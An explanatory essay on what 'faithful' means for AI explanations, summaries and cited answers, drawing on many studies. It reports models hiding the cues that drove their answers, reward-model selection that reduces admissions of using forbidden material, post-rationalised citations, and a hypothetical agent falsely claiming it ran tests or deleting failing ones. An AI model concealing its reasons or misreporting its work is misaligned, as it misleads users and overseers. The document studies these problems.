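# Explanation faithfulness as a criterion for generated text: whether it applies to summaries and cited answers, and whether the methods that enforce it transfer

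## Explanations, summaries and cited answers, and the two senses of faithful

Researchers call a language model's summary faithful if it accurately represents the source document, and they call a model's explanation faithful if it accurately represents the computation that produced the model's answer. Both uses are well established, and because they share a word, people often mistake a finding about one kind of faithfulness for a finding about the other.

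The difference now matters in practice because several techniques make short explanations score as more faithful, and one technique's developers have suggested that it could lead to criteria for generated text in general. That possibility depends on what "faithful" means for text that isn't an explanation.

### Four kinds of text

A natural language explanation is free text in which a model states reasons for its answer. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, give a typical case from e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with human-written explanations. One sentence describes a woman asleep at home, and the other describes a woman making a shushing sign at the camera. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The desired output is the label "contradiction" and the explanation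 that the woman cannot be asleep and make a sign at the same time.

The reason can come before the answer, with it or after it. Putting the reason first is usually called chain of thought, where the model writes out intermediate steps and then answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a juggler who has 16 balls, half of them golf balls, and half of the golf balls blue. The model works out that there are 8 golf balls, then that 4 of those are blue, and then answers 4. In self-rationalisation, which Yuan and colleagues use, one model generates the label and then the explanation as a single output. A separate component can also write a justification after the answer is fixed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses this last arrangement as its example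 of text that can read well with no guarantee of faithfulness, since the component learns from explanations that people wrote and may have no access to what the model did.

The order matters because a model generates each word from the text before it, so its answer can be influenced by steps it has already written but not by a justification it writes afterwards. Even steps written first may not influence the answer. Wang and colleagues report experiments in which the model's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote the steps, and it produced steps to fit that answer.

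A highlight explanation consists of the input words, word pairs or phrases that score as most important to the model's answer. For the two women above, it might be the words "asleep" and "shushing", one from each sentence, either separately or as a pair. An attribution method produces the scores by estimating how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The reader has to guess why the words mattered, but a researcher can check the explanation fairly directly by deleting the words and running the model again to see whether the answer changes.

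A summary is a shorter version of a document that preserves its main content. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) takes as an example a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, a British Conservative politician who had just won his party's nomination for mayor of London. One of the systems in the study reduced the article to a single sentence to the effect that Goldsmith would run in the London mayoral election. "Abstractive" means that the system composes new sentences rather than just copying some from the article.

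The last kind of text is the cited answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a search component fetches documents relevant to a question, and the model writes an answer with those documents in its input. Many such systems also attach references. In an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), a system asked for the biggest penguin in the world names the emperor penguin and attaches a reference to document 0 to both the name and the word "tallest". Wallat and colleagues regard a citation that the model generates along with its answer as a special form of self-explanation. They cite a dictionary definition of "attribute", which is to explain something by indicating a cause. On that view, the reference after "tallest" both directs the reader to a document that supports the word and indicates where the model got it.

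### Faithful to a source, faithful to a process

Source faithfulness means that a text adds nothing to a given document and distorts nothing in it. Summarisation researchers were using the word this way by 2017, when *Faithful to the Original* addressed what it called the faithfulness problem. Its method extracted factual statements from the source sentence and conditioned the summariser on both the statements and the sentence. The paper reported that this cut "fake" summaries on a standard benchmark by 80%.

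Maynez and colleagues then gave a definition that annotators could apply, under which a summary contains a hallucination if the document doesn't support some part of it. The summary may paraphrase the document and include anything a reader could infer from it. The researchers distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material from elsewhere. The Goldsmith article mentions Sadiq Khan as a likely rival, so calling Khan a former mayor of London is an intrinsic hallucination, while renaming the candidate Nigel is an extrinsic one.

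They had three annotators judge one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four systems and by the journalists who wrote the articles. Between 73% and 79% of the systems' summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as unsupported. These were small models by present standards, so their rates are weak evidence about current systems. The journalists' rate, which is still informative, was 77%, because the sentence that introduces a BBC article often carries background that the article never repeats. A professional who knows the story can therefore write good sentences that fail the criterion about three times out of four. The journalists did clearly better only on intrinsic hallucinations, which appeared in 7% of their summaries and 17% to 20% of the systems'.

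Process faithfulness is how accurately a text describes what led the model to its output. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the phrase "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 paper and define a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing and sensible a text appears to a human reader. They also concede that the field has no consistent formal definition of faithfulness. An explanation is far shorter than the computation it describes and must leave something out, so they recommend that researchers measure degrees of faithfulness instead of classifying explanations as faithful or unfaithful.

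The two senses of faithfulness require different kinds of evidence. People can check a summary by comparing it with its document, as the annotators of the BBC summaries did, but they can't compare an explanation directly with the model's process. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from the evaluation of process faithfulness, arguing that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. Researchers must instead run experiments in which they change the input or the model and draw conclusions from the effect on the output.

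A text can have one kind of faithfulness and lack the other. Suppose that a model's training data included a great deal about the London election, and that the model writes its sentence about Goldsmith largely from parametric memory (what it learned in training) rather than from the article. The sentence agrees with the article in every word, so its source faithfulness is perfect. If the model then adds that it took the sentence from the article, it misdescribes its process, and comparing the summary with the article would not reveal this. An experiment might reveal it. If someone replaced Goldsmith's name throughout the article and the model still wrote "Goldsmith", the article would clearly not have been its source for the name.

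For the reverse case, suppose the model's summary calls Goldsmith the Labour candidate. (One system in the 2020 study made a similar error, describing a Conservative MP named "Zac Goldwin" with a bid to become Labour's candidate.) The model's explanation is that it wrote "Labour" because the word appears near Goldsmith's name, in a sentence about his rival. If that is what happened, the explanation has process faithfulness, because it accurately reports the reasoning, even though the reasoning was bad and the summary is wrong.

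Accurate reports of bad reasoning also appear in experiments. Wang and colleagues describe studies in which the experimenter adds a cue to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is A. Models often switch to A and then give reasons that don't mention the remark. In some of these studies, a model is scored as faithful if it acknowledges the cue, so "I chose A because you suggested it" would count as faithful even though the user's suggestion is a poor reason for the answer.

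### Factual truth

Neither sense of faithfulness is the same as truth. One summary of the Goldsmith article correctly dates the mayoral election to 2016, but the article does not mention the date, so it is a hallucination by the definition above. A summary that accurately repeats a false statement from its document is faithful to the source but still false. Wallat and colleagues make the same observation about answers that accurately cite a mistaken document.

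The two seldom diverged in the systems of 2020. In the best of them, 26.9% of summaries were faithful to the article, and counting those with true additions raised the share to only 34.7%. Over 90% of that system's hallucinations were errors. Maynez and colleagues nevertheless argue that true additions are acceptable where they improve a summary, and they note that researchers had reached no consensus on the point. A writer summarising a football match for fans will draw on background knowledge, and readers may well want that, but a lawyer who needs to know what a contract contains presumably wants nothing from outside it.

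The same study also suggests that source faithfulness and truth are separate quantities when measured. The best automatic score available, which estimated whether the document entailed the summary, had a rank correlation of 0.43 with human judgements of faithfulness and 0.26 with human judgements of factual truth. Someone who tunes a system against such a score is mainly optimizing for agreement with the document.

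An explanation can be faithful to a model's process without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should be able to interpret a model's wrong predictions just as well as its right ones. A test that compares an explanation with the correct answer, or with the reasons a person would have given, therefore doesn't measure faithfulness in this sense. Yet two of the measures of reasoning faithfulness that Wang and colleagues collect depend on correctness. One classes a case as unfaithful when the answer is right and the reasoning is wrong. The other classes a case as faithful when the reasoning and the answer are both correct or both incorrect. Neither measures process faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, because a model can reach a right answer through faulty steps and report those steps exactly.

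Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. Wallat and colleagues point out that the model may have generated the answer from its training and attached the reference afterwards, which they call post-rationalisation. They reserve the term "citation faithfulness" for a citation whose document both supports the statement and causally influenced it, so their criterion includes both senses of faithful.

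Wang and colleagues conclude that many researchers confuse the two senses. Their evidence is thin, since they quote only one earlier survey, which defines "faithfulness hallucination" as divergence from the user's input or a lack of self-consistency, and they do not count how common such definitions are. Other papers support their conclusion, though. Wallat and colleagues found that work on cited answers uses "answer faithfulness" to mean that the cited document supports the answer, while another paper in the same field uses "faithfulness" for whether the documents influence the model at all. Yuan and colleagues remark that research on chain of thought takes faithfulness to mean agreement between the explanation and the predicted answer, whereas Wang and colleagues, who survey that same research, describe it as concerned with the model's actual reasoning process. So when a paper reports that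 a method "improves faithfulness", the reader has to look up the measure to learn what has improved.

### The claim about generated text

The question of whether explanation faithfulness can serve as a criterion for other text comes from a paper by Yuan and colleagues, posted as a preprint in December 2024 and published in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. Their method extracts highlight explanations from a trained model and feeds them as a graph into the model that writes the natural language explanation (NLE). In both versions, they end the introduction by calling the work "a stepping stone for addressing additional criteria for NLE and generated text", and they use similar words in the abstract.

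Yuan and colleagues did not test the method on summaries or cited answers. Their experiments cover explanations on three reasoning datasets: e-SNLI; a set of multiple-choice questions; and ComVE, in which the model picks which of two statements goes against common sense. The main models were T5-large and BART-large, two fairly small models that read the whole input before they write. The published version adds a test on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model of the type now common in chatbots. In their limitations section, they encourage others to try the method in additional domains.

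The gains were uneven even among explanations. The main measure was a counterfactual test in which the researchers inserted an adjective into the input and, if the answer changed, checked whether the new explanation mentioned the adjective. With T5-large on e-SNLI, among the items whose answer changed, the share of explanations that omitted the adjective fell from 47.7% to 33.3% in the best of the main results. On ComVE, the corresponding share fell from 92.4% to 87.5%. Because the benefit differed so much between two datasets of short explanations, these results give little basis for predicting how the method would affect a summary of a long article.

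The claim is also loosely worded. "Additional criteria" could mean that faithfulness should be a criterion for other text as well as explanations. It could also mean that the same technique might enforce a different criterion, such as freedom from redundancy, which Yuan and colleagues assessed for explanations. The paper does not develop either idea, and both would need evidence from text that is not an explanation.

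### Three meanings of transfer

Asking whether the methods "transfer" raises at least three questions, and answering yes to one leaves the others unanswered.

Transferring the test means reusing a measure of faithfulness on a new kind of text. Wallat and colleagues did this when they took a strategy that earlier researchers had used to evaluate chains of thought and applied it to citations. They found that the model had post-rationalised up to 57% of the citations. They used no method for improving faithfulness. A test can also fail to transfer. In the counterfactual test, an explanation that omits the decisive adjective has left out something it should have included, but a summary that omits an adjective may still be good, so the test would need a new justification before its score meant anything for summaries.

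Transferring the method means applying the technique in a new setting, with training on the new kind of text. For the graph-guided method, this would mean building a summariser or question-answering system that takes highlights as input, and comparing it with the same system without them. Such an experiment could improve faithfulness in only one of the two senses. A summariser given the important words of an article might stay closer to the article, and so improve source faithfulness, without its summary being any more informative about how the model produced it.

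Transfer of the trained behaviour is the most demanding of the three. It requires that a model trained to explain its answers more faithfully also does better at writing summaries or cited answers, with no further training. That would suggest that the model had learned something general about reporting its sources or its reasons. Yuan and colleagues did not look for this effect. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) addresses a related question and gives some reason for caution. It compared a language model with three search agents produced by training that model further with rewards for correct answers. About one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia, and the agents post-rationalised at about the same rate as the original model, one of them slightly more. The study is small, with a single base model, and the training rewarded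 correctness, not faithful explanation. But it does show that one property of an answer can improve while a closely related property stays the same.

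## How faithfulness differs from plausibility

Plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, is how convincing an explanation is to people, so it depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a lay reader while a doctor spots its flaws. The explanation's faithfulness is the same for both readers, because faithfulness depends only on the explanation and the model.

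Researchers usually measure plausibility by asking people to rate a model's explanations or by comparing them with explanations people wrote. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that comparing against a single human explanation turns one person's reasons into the standard. Two people who both label a post as hate speech may have different reasons, and a model's explanation could be equally plausible with either.

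### Four combinations

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a language model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy from medical records. The explanation given to the physician attributes the prediction to the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level, which sound medically relevant, but the prediction was actually based on something like the weekday of the appointment. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and the physician may accept the prediction because of it.

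Small changes to the case give the other combinations. If the model had relied on the blood count and the serotonin level, the same explanation would be both plausible and faithful, though the prediction could still be wrong. If the model relied on the day of the week and its explanation cited that, the explanation would be faithful but implausible, and the physician would have good reason to ignore the prediction. If the model relied on the day of the week but its explanation cited the patient's postcode, the explanation would be neither plausible nor faithful. The physician would learn nothing true about the model, but probably wouldn't trust the explanation.

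Jacovi and Goldberg write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario". Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether someone will reoffend, with an explanation the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. In the epilepsy case, a physician who reads about the postcode and one who reads about serotonin are equally misinformed about the model, but the second is much more likely to act on what they read. The danger depends on the reader treating the explanation as an account of how the model reached its prediction. Readers also can't rely on noticing the problem. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its prediction was wrong.

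### What human ratings can establish

Jacovi and Goldberg's case against using human ratings to evaluate faithfulness can be set out as four premises:

1. Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and the process that produced the answer.
2. Raters see the input, the answer and the explanation, but not the process.
3. People who see only these things can judge only how the explanation reads, given what they know about the subject.
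4. How an explanation reads is not a reliable sign of whether it matches the process.

If all four hold, ratings measure plausibility and cannot establish faithfulness.

The first premise is true by definition, so someone who rejects it is talking about another property. The claim that raters don't see the process is usually true, but researchers could run their studies differently. For example, they could remove the serotonin level from the patient's record, run the model again, and tell the raters whether the prediction changed. The ratings would then carry some information about the process, but that information would come from the experiment, and it isn't obvious what the raters would add.

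Jacovi and Goldberg describe forward simulation as one way people can help evaluate explanations. People see the input and the explanation and try to predict the model's answer. The score depends on the model's actual answer, so it reflects more than the raters' opinions.

They are more sceptical of studies that measure whether explanations help users make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and perform better, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. The same system could do well in forward simulation, because on a yes-or-no question, someone who knew the right answer and had noticed the pattern could predict the model's answer every time.

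Raters can judge slightly more than how an explanation reads, because they can sometimes show that it is unfaithful. If the explanation is that the model used the serotonin level in the record, and the record contains no serotonin level, a rater can tell that the explanation is false. But raters can't show that an explanation is faithful, because one that passes every such check may still misdescribe how the model produced its output. Expertise in machine learning doesn't help much. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 2019 study in which even experts trusted explanations too much.

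Experiments can test whether convincing explanations tend to be faithful. If the two nearly always went together, plausibility ratings would be good indirect evidence of faithfulness. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports experiments in which models could exploit a planted shortcut. Some training methods made the models' explanations more plausible but improved a measure of faithfulness less consistently. Another method made the models more robust to changes in the shortcut but made their explanations less faithful. The explanations were attribution scores, so these results may not apply to explanations written in sentences.

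### Training on human preferences

Agarwal and colleagues argue that language model training favours plausibility. Models first learn to write as people do from trillions of words of human writing. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the models to produce responses that human evaluators prefer. An evaluator who prefers a coherent explanation rewards the model for coherence whether or not the explanation is accurate. They conclude that this in effect trains models for plausibility and could conflict with faithfulness, but they offer no experiment of their own to show that it does.

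Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested something close to this in *Truthful or Fabricated?*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, algebra problems and a "math book" that contained the solutions, and told it not to use them. A reward model, which stands in for a human judge and likewise saw only the text, then chose the best of several responses. Choosing from 16 responses instead of generating just one raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, but the share of responses that admitted to using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

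These figures alone don't show that selection made the model's explanations less faithful. The advantage from having the solution in the prompt shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 percentage points, which means much of the accuracy gain must have come from elsewhere. The second task gives clearer evidence. The model had to fill in a pronoun in a sentence that mentioned someone's profession, and was told not to rely on gender stereotypes. Selection raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the effect of mentioning the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. But the share of responses that acknowledged the profession's influence rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

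Ferreira and colleagues also gave the reward model information about the process. They replaced the solution or the profession with something neutral, ran the language model again, and treated any change in its answer as a sign that it had relied on the forbidden material. The reward model was then better able to penalise concealment, and the language model gave fewer misleading explanations. This is good evidence that the reward model's lack of information about the process was part of the problem. However, both tasks provided a useful cue and forbade its use, so the results are little evidence of how often ordinary preference training has the same effect.

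Agarwal and colleagues think that whether faithfulness matters more than plausibility depends on the use. A physician who must decide whether to rely on a diagnosis needs a faithful explanation, even if it looks odd. A student who asks for the value of 5! (5 factorial) has no use for an account of how the model found the answer, which may have been memorized. The student needs to see that 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, and Agarwal and colleagues call this a case for plausibility. But a convincing derivation with a mistake in it would mislead the student, who needs a correct explanation of factorials, whether or not it is faithful.

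Other researchers also put the user first. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) suggests that explanations that make sense in users' context may serve them better than exhaustive detail about the algorithm. Some of the users it quotes wanted concrete examples and explanations linked to the care context. The paper proposes giving up completeness but not accuracy, which is compatible with treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. It acknowledges, however, a risk of invented explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues want explanations that help people act. They consider faithfulness necessary, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but not sufficient, because a faithful one may be too technical to use.

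### Misreading a faithful explanation

A reader can also misunderstand a faithful explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) studies systems in which a selector picks some words from the input and a predictor gives an answer after seeing only those words. Researchers have generally accepted the selected words as a faithful highlight explanation, because the predictor provably used no other part of the input.

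The paper's example is a review by someone who found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. It therefore classifies the review as negative and passes only the word "disappointed" to the predictor, which outputs "negative". The predictor did rely on "disappointed", and a reader will naturally conclude that the system judged the review by that word. But the system would have output "positive" if the film had been about Hawaii.

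The selector could also encode the answer in its selection, for example by picking words from the start of the text for one label and from the end for the other. To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict a system's answer from only the positions of the selected words. On a set of two-label film reviews, the classifier scored 69% for one system and 54% for another, where guessing would score 50%. They note that this shows only that nothing in the design prevents the predictors from using the positions, not that they did so.

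Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people take an explanation as a description of causes and also read intentions into it, such as "the system summarised the text and then decided". Faithfulness covers only the causes. They call a faithful explanation "human-aligned" if the system also behaves as readers will assume from the explanation. They deny that making explanations more plausible would solve the problem, because the reader wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. They propose that the system should first make its decision from the full text, then select words, and then verify that those words alone lead to the same answer. Readers can then correctly take the words as evidence for the decision.

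Researchers can use human judgement to find out how readers interpret an explanation, but they need experiments to find out whether that interpretation is true of the model. Suppose the epilepsy model highlights the word "serotonin" in a patient's record. The physician may assume that the serotonin level was abnormal, when the model was responding to the fact that someone had ordered the test. Asking physicians what they take the highlight to mean tells researchers which claim to test.

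### A comparison of three kinds of highlight

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, measured faithfulness and a proxy for plausibility on the same explanations. They compared highlights of single words, word pairs and phrase pairs, where each pair links the two parts of an input. The inputs came from SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset on which e-SNLI is based, and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset of claims and evidence. They compared the three kinds of highlight in 12 cases, which combined the two datasets with two small models (BERT and BART) and three attribution methods for each kind.

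They split faithfulness into two measures. Comprehensiveness is how often the model's answer changes when the highlighted words are removed. Sufficiency is how often the model gives the same answer when it sees only the highlighted words. The researchers averaged both measures over highlights of different sizes. Phrase pairs contain more words than the other kinds, so they matched the number of words removed or kept. As a proxy for plausibility, they measured agreement with the words and phrases that human annotators had marked as important.

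Single words had the best comprehensiveness in 7 of the 12 cases and word pairs in the other 5, so phrase pairs never came first. Phrase pairs agreed best with the annotators' words in 8 cases, word pairs in 4 and single words in none, by the scores in the paper. For example, with BERT on FEVER and attention as the attribution method, phrase pairs scored 68.7% and single words 56.9%. In 10 of the 12 cases, single words agreed with the annotators less than randomly chosen words did.

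Sun and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the extra words in a phrase, which make it read more naturally but often contribute nothing to the model's answer. They suggest that the most faithful explanations might be less plausible to users. But their results show this trade-off for only one of the two aspects of faithfulness. The results for the other aspect, sufficiency, favored phrases over single words, with phrase pairs doing best in 7 cases and single words in only 3.

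The agreement scores also partly reflect the form of the highlight. With BERT on SNLI, randomly chosen phrase pairs scored 77.0%, higher than those from two of the three attribution methods. A highlight can apparently look more human because it consists of phrases, regardless of what the model did. A stricter measure, which compared whole pairs with the annotators' pairs, separated the methods better. Phrase pairs from attention scored 57.4% and random ones 33.8%.

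No one rated the explanations in this study, and the annotators had marked the words that justified a label without knowing what either model did. The models are small and the inputs short. The comparison is still direct, and choosing the highlights that agreed most with people would usually have meant choosing a kind that never came first on comprehensiveness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, treats plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness as complementary, so researchers need to measure each.

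### Correctness as a third property

For summaries and cited answers, whether the source supports the text also differs from whether the model used the source to write it. Suppose the hospital's model also answers questions about patients. Asked when a patient last had a seizure, it replies "in March" and cites a letter from the clinic. A busy physician may find the answer convincing without opening the letter, which makes it plausible. A colleague can read the letter to check whether it reports a seizure in March and none later. Neither the physician's impression nor the colleague's reading shows whether the letter led the model to write "March", since the model may have added the citation afterwards.

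Whether a document supports a statement depends only on the document and the statement. This makes support different from plausibility, which depends on the reader, and from process faithfulness, which depends on how the model works. Citation correctness and source faithfulness are both questions of support, with source faithfulness covering a whole summary. A summary that correctly reports a surprising result can seem implausible, and readers can find a summary plausible even if it contains an invented figure.

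The argument against human ratings doesn't apply to this property, because someone who checks a citation can see both the document and the statement. People still make mistakes and sometimes disagree, especially when support depends on an inference or the statement is vague. But they can resolve many disagreements by pointing to a passage, which they can't do when they disagree about what went on inside a model.

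Comparing a model's output with human annotations can measure different properties in different texts. Comparing a model's highlights with words that people marked measures plausibility, because people marked the words that seemed important to them. For citations, researchers measure correctness by using people's judgements of which documents support which statements.

Proposals to improve faithfulness can easily target a different property instead. Agarwal and colleagues, who define faithfulness much as Jacovi and Goldberg do, suggest that developers could improve it by fine-tuning models on expert-quality datasets in which the explanations follow correct reasoning patterns. A model trained this way might well write correct explanations more often. But the dataset contains no information about the model's own process, so someone would have to test the model to find out whether it follows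 the reasoning it writes down.

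## Which kinds of text can be faithful to the process that produced them

A physician who reads that a patient last had a seizure "in March", with a reference to a letter from the clinic, will probably assume that the model found the date in the letter. If she reads a translation of the same letter, she makes no such assumption about where each word came from. She only expects the translation to mean what the letter means. So process faithfulness may be a criterion for some generated text and irrelevant to the rest. The argument for drawing the line there runs as follows:

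1. A text should be accurate about whatever it leads readers to think it represents.
2. Explanations, citations and reports of one's own work lead readers to think that they represent how an output came about.
3. Some other texts, such as translations and stories, do not.
4. Therefore process faithfulness is a criterion for explanations, citations and reports of work, but not for translations and stories.

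### What readers take a text to represent

The first premise generalises Jacovi and Goldberg's argument about highlights, that a system should work the way readers will assume from its explanation. Developers can't dictate those assumptions, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect them to vary with the task. If a system doesn't work the way readers are likely to assume, its developer can change the system or its presentation, for example by labelling highlighted words "evidence found after the decision".

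The premise needs a limit, because people attribute intentions to almost anything. Jacovi and Goldberg mention a 1944 experiment in which participants attributed emotions and intentions to animated shapes. They also note that someone who sees a model always translate "doctor" with masculine forms may conclude that it believes all doctors are men. If every such attribution counted, the third premise would be false, and translations would need process faithfulness too.

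A sensible limit is to count only what readers take a text to tell them, not everything they infer from it. A cough may suggest that a patient has a cold, but it isn't a statement and can't be inaccurate. The masculine forms are likewise evidence about the model. If the model adds that it chose them because the letter refers to the doctor as "he", that is a statement about its process and may be false.

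The second premise is plausible, but the evidence about what readers believe is limited. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentences in a model's reasoning influenced a later one. They took the reasoning that two models wrote for 15 school maths problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence. Eighty participants answered 50 questions, each time trying to pick the one influence from four candidate sentences. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time.

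In one question, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Most readers would presumably pick the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint. Deleting that sentence made no difference, because the model could still find the length in the problem itself. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without that remark the model wrote something else next. The test therefore partly measures whether people can predict how a model will phrase its next remark, which is different from understanding how it reached its answer. Participants also had to choose something, so the results don't show that readers form such beliefs unprompted. But they suggest that readers who try to reconstruct a model's process from its reasoning get many of the details wrong.

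### Hard cases

A translation seems to fall clearly outside the criterion. If a model translates a Danish letter into Korean by way of English, the result may be worse, but it isn't inaccurate about how the model produced it, because it contains no claim about that. A note that the text was "translated directly from the Danish" would be a false claim about the process.

When a story includes an invented sentence such as "I wrote this in the winter after my father died," readers attribute it to the narrator. If someone publishes the same text as a memoir, readers will take the sentence as a report of how the book was written, and that report will be false. We therefore can't tell from the wording alone whether the faithfulness criterion applies to a text.

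People can also have good reasons to ask where a story came from. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) discusses writers who want compensation because developers trained models on their work. Paying them fairly would require knowing which books contributed to which outputs. But that is a question about the model, and readers haven't been misled if the story doesn't show which books contributed to it.

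"I am 90% sure" is harder to classify because readers can take it in two ways. It may describe the model's state when it answered, so process faithfulness would apply. Or it may be a forecast that nine in ten answers given with this figure will be right, which is a claim about accuracy. A developer could make the forecast accurate by giving each answer the model's past success rate on similar questions. The figure would then be useful without describing anything that happened inside the model.

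Text can also be faithful to the process that produced it without helping readers judge whether it is correct. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that labelled claims true or false and displayed a certainty for each label. The certainty was calculated from the model's internal scores for the two labels, so it described the model. For instance, the system correctly classified a claim about windmills as false "with 31% certainty". If 31% were the chance that the label was right, it would be a reason to believe the opposite. The claims were also chosen so that the system was right on half of those with high certainty and half of those with low certainty, which meant that the figure gave participants no information about whether to believe a label. They still followed the system 62.6% of the time when its certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low.

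The last case is an agent (a model that can take actions such as running programs) that edits some code and writes, "I ran the tests and they pass." The criterion clearly applies, because the sentence makes a claim about what the agent did as well as a claim about the code. If the agent never ran the tests but they would have passed, the claim about the code is true and the claim about what the agent did is false. The false claim matters to the user because it was their only reason to believe that the tests pass.

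If the system records the agent's commands, this claim can be checked without experiments on the model, unlike most claims about a model's process. The record would also show whether the agent had deleted the failing tests and run only the rest. An agent that did so could truthfully write the same sentence, but a user would wrongly conclude that the code worked as intended.

### Summaries and their origin

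A summary seems to be the same kind of text as a translation, since readers mainly want it to agree with the document. One could object that readers of "a summary of the attached report" also assume the model drew it from the report. If that assumption counts, the second premise covers summaries too, and it becomes hard to say what the criterion excludes.

The objection is partly right. The word "summary" suggests that the text came from the report, so a model that wrote one from parametric memory without using the report would mislead readers even if every sentence agreed with it. But readers assume only that the content came from the report, not that the summary shows why the model chose each sentence. Testing that assumption would only require establishing whether the report influenced the text, which is much less than researchers ask of an explanation.

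It is also unclear how much the assumption matters to someone who only wants to know what this report contains, since an accurate and complete summary gives them that. How the summary was produced matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the system's next hundred summaries without checking them. A model that writes about contracts from its memory of typical ones will do well until it is given an unusual one.

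Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who take highlighted words as a summary assume that the system chose them without an answer in mind. Readers of written summaries may assume the same. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant and then summarises the application for the hiring manager. Because it has already decided against the applicant, it mentions a gap in employment and leaves out a relevant degree. The summary has source faithfulness, but the manager will mistake a case for rejection for a neutral summary. She could discover the omission by reading the application, but not the reason for it.

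These examples suggest that the argument's conclusion should be about claims rather than kinds of text. Process faithfulness applies to whatever a text conveys about how it was produced. That includes nearly everything in an explanation, one part of an agent's report, very little in most summaries and usually nothing in a translation.

### Evidence that readers can check

Even if a citation does convey something about how it was produced, readers may have no use for that information. Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argues that when an AI system advises a person on a decision, an explanation helps only so far as it lets the person verify the advice, and that faithfulness is "largely irrelevant". For example, if a system reports that a maze is solvable and highlights a path, the user can check the answer by tracing the path, regardless of how the system found it.

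The paper compares 29 tasks from earlier studies to see whether people working with the AI system did better than either the people or the system alone. It classifies the explanations in five of the tasks as allowing verification, and the combination did better in all five. The combination did not do better in 21 of the others. It did in the remaining three, but people did just as well when they saw only the system's recommendation and confidence. The pattern is striking, though hindsight could have influenced the judgement of which explanations allow verification. Fok limits the argument to decisions about individual cases and accepts that faithful explanations may help people who debug or audit a system.

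The fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, which is also a chapter of Sun's thesis, gives this view some support. Its 208 participants, recruited online, each assessed eight claims, including one that a scone can contain a third of a person's recommended daily calories. For each claim, they saw the system's verdict and certainty, and could open the two short documents the verdict was based on. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of what had raised or lowered the system's certainty. Instead of an explanation, a control group saw a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. The system was wrong about half of the claims.

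In a pilot, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true. The participants read the documents and largely ignored the system, which gives some support to Fok's argument. In the main study, the researchers therefore asked participants to choose between using the system's prediction and doing more research, with five minutes for each claim.

Across the three groups, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened neither. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people followed the links. Participants reported using the documents in 67.8% of their decisions and the explanations in 51.8%. They used the system's prediction 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong, and the type of explanation did not significantly affect these rates.

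The study provides weaker evidence on whether the documents protected people from bad advice, because all three groups had access to them. Even with the documents one click away, participants accepted more than a third of the wrong predictions. Explanations also partly replaced reading, as 83% of the control group opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% of the groups that saw explanations.

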